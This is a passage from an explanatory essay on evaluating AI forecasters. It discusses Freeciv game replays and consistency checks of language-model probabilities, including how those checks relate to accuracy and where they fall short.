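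Replays also let us test a single probability, which no real event allows. If a forecaster gives this civilization a 70% chance of surviving as a democracy, we can run 100 replays and compare the forecast with the share in which the democracy survives. That share estimates the true probability to within about nine percentage points.

Alexander hopes that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. If they are, the game could show how much to discount an AI system's causal forecasts. But a model could also do well by learning the game's rules, which are fixed and written down. Training a model on thousands of replays might improve its forecasts about Freeciv without improving its estimates about tax cuts.

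### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Some errors are visible without an outcome, a verdict or a second opinion. If a critic says there is a 70% chance that an argument is sound and a 60% chance that one of its premises is true, at least one number is wrong, because a sound argument has only true premises.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into an automatic test. A program takes a question, generates related ones, such as its opposite, a paraphrase, or a combination with another question, and puts each to the model separately. Like Andrews and Sarkar, they measure inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores 0.010, the threshold for failing. Giving 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although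 both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because small differences in probability matter more there.

The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on more than 1,000 questions settled in mid-2024. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including those about conditional probabilities, while other rules gave little indication of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues hope such checks can give immediate feedback on long-range forecasts, and they published 3,000 checks on questions that won't have answers until 2028.

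A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models doesn't show that consistency makes a model accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both. The researchers tested whether it does by building a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they were consistent with each other. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

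A system can easily pass all the consistency checks even if its estimates have nothing to do with the truth. It can give 50% to every basic claim, treat the claims as independent, and calculate every other probability from those. A believer in an elaborate conspiracy theory can be just as consistent. Consistency checks can therefore show that an estimate of 70% is wrong, but not that it is right.
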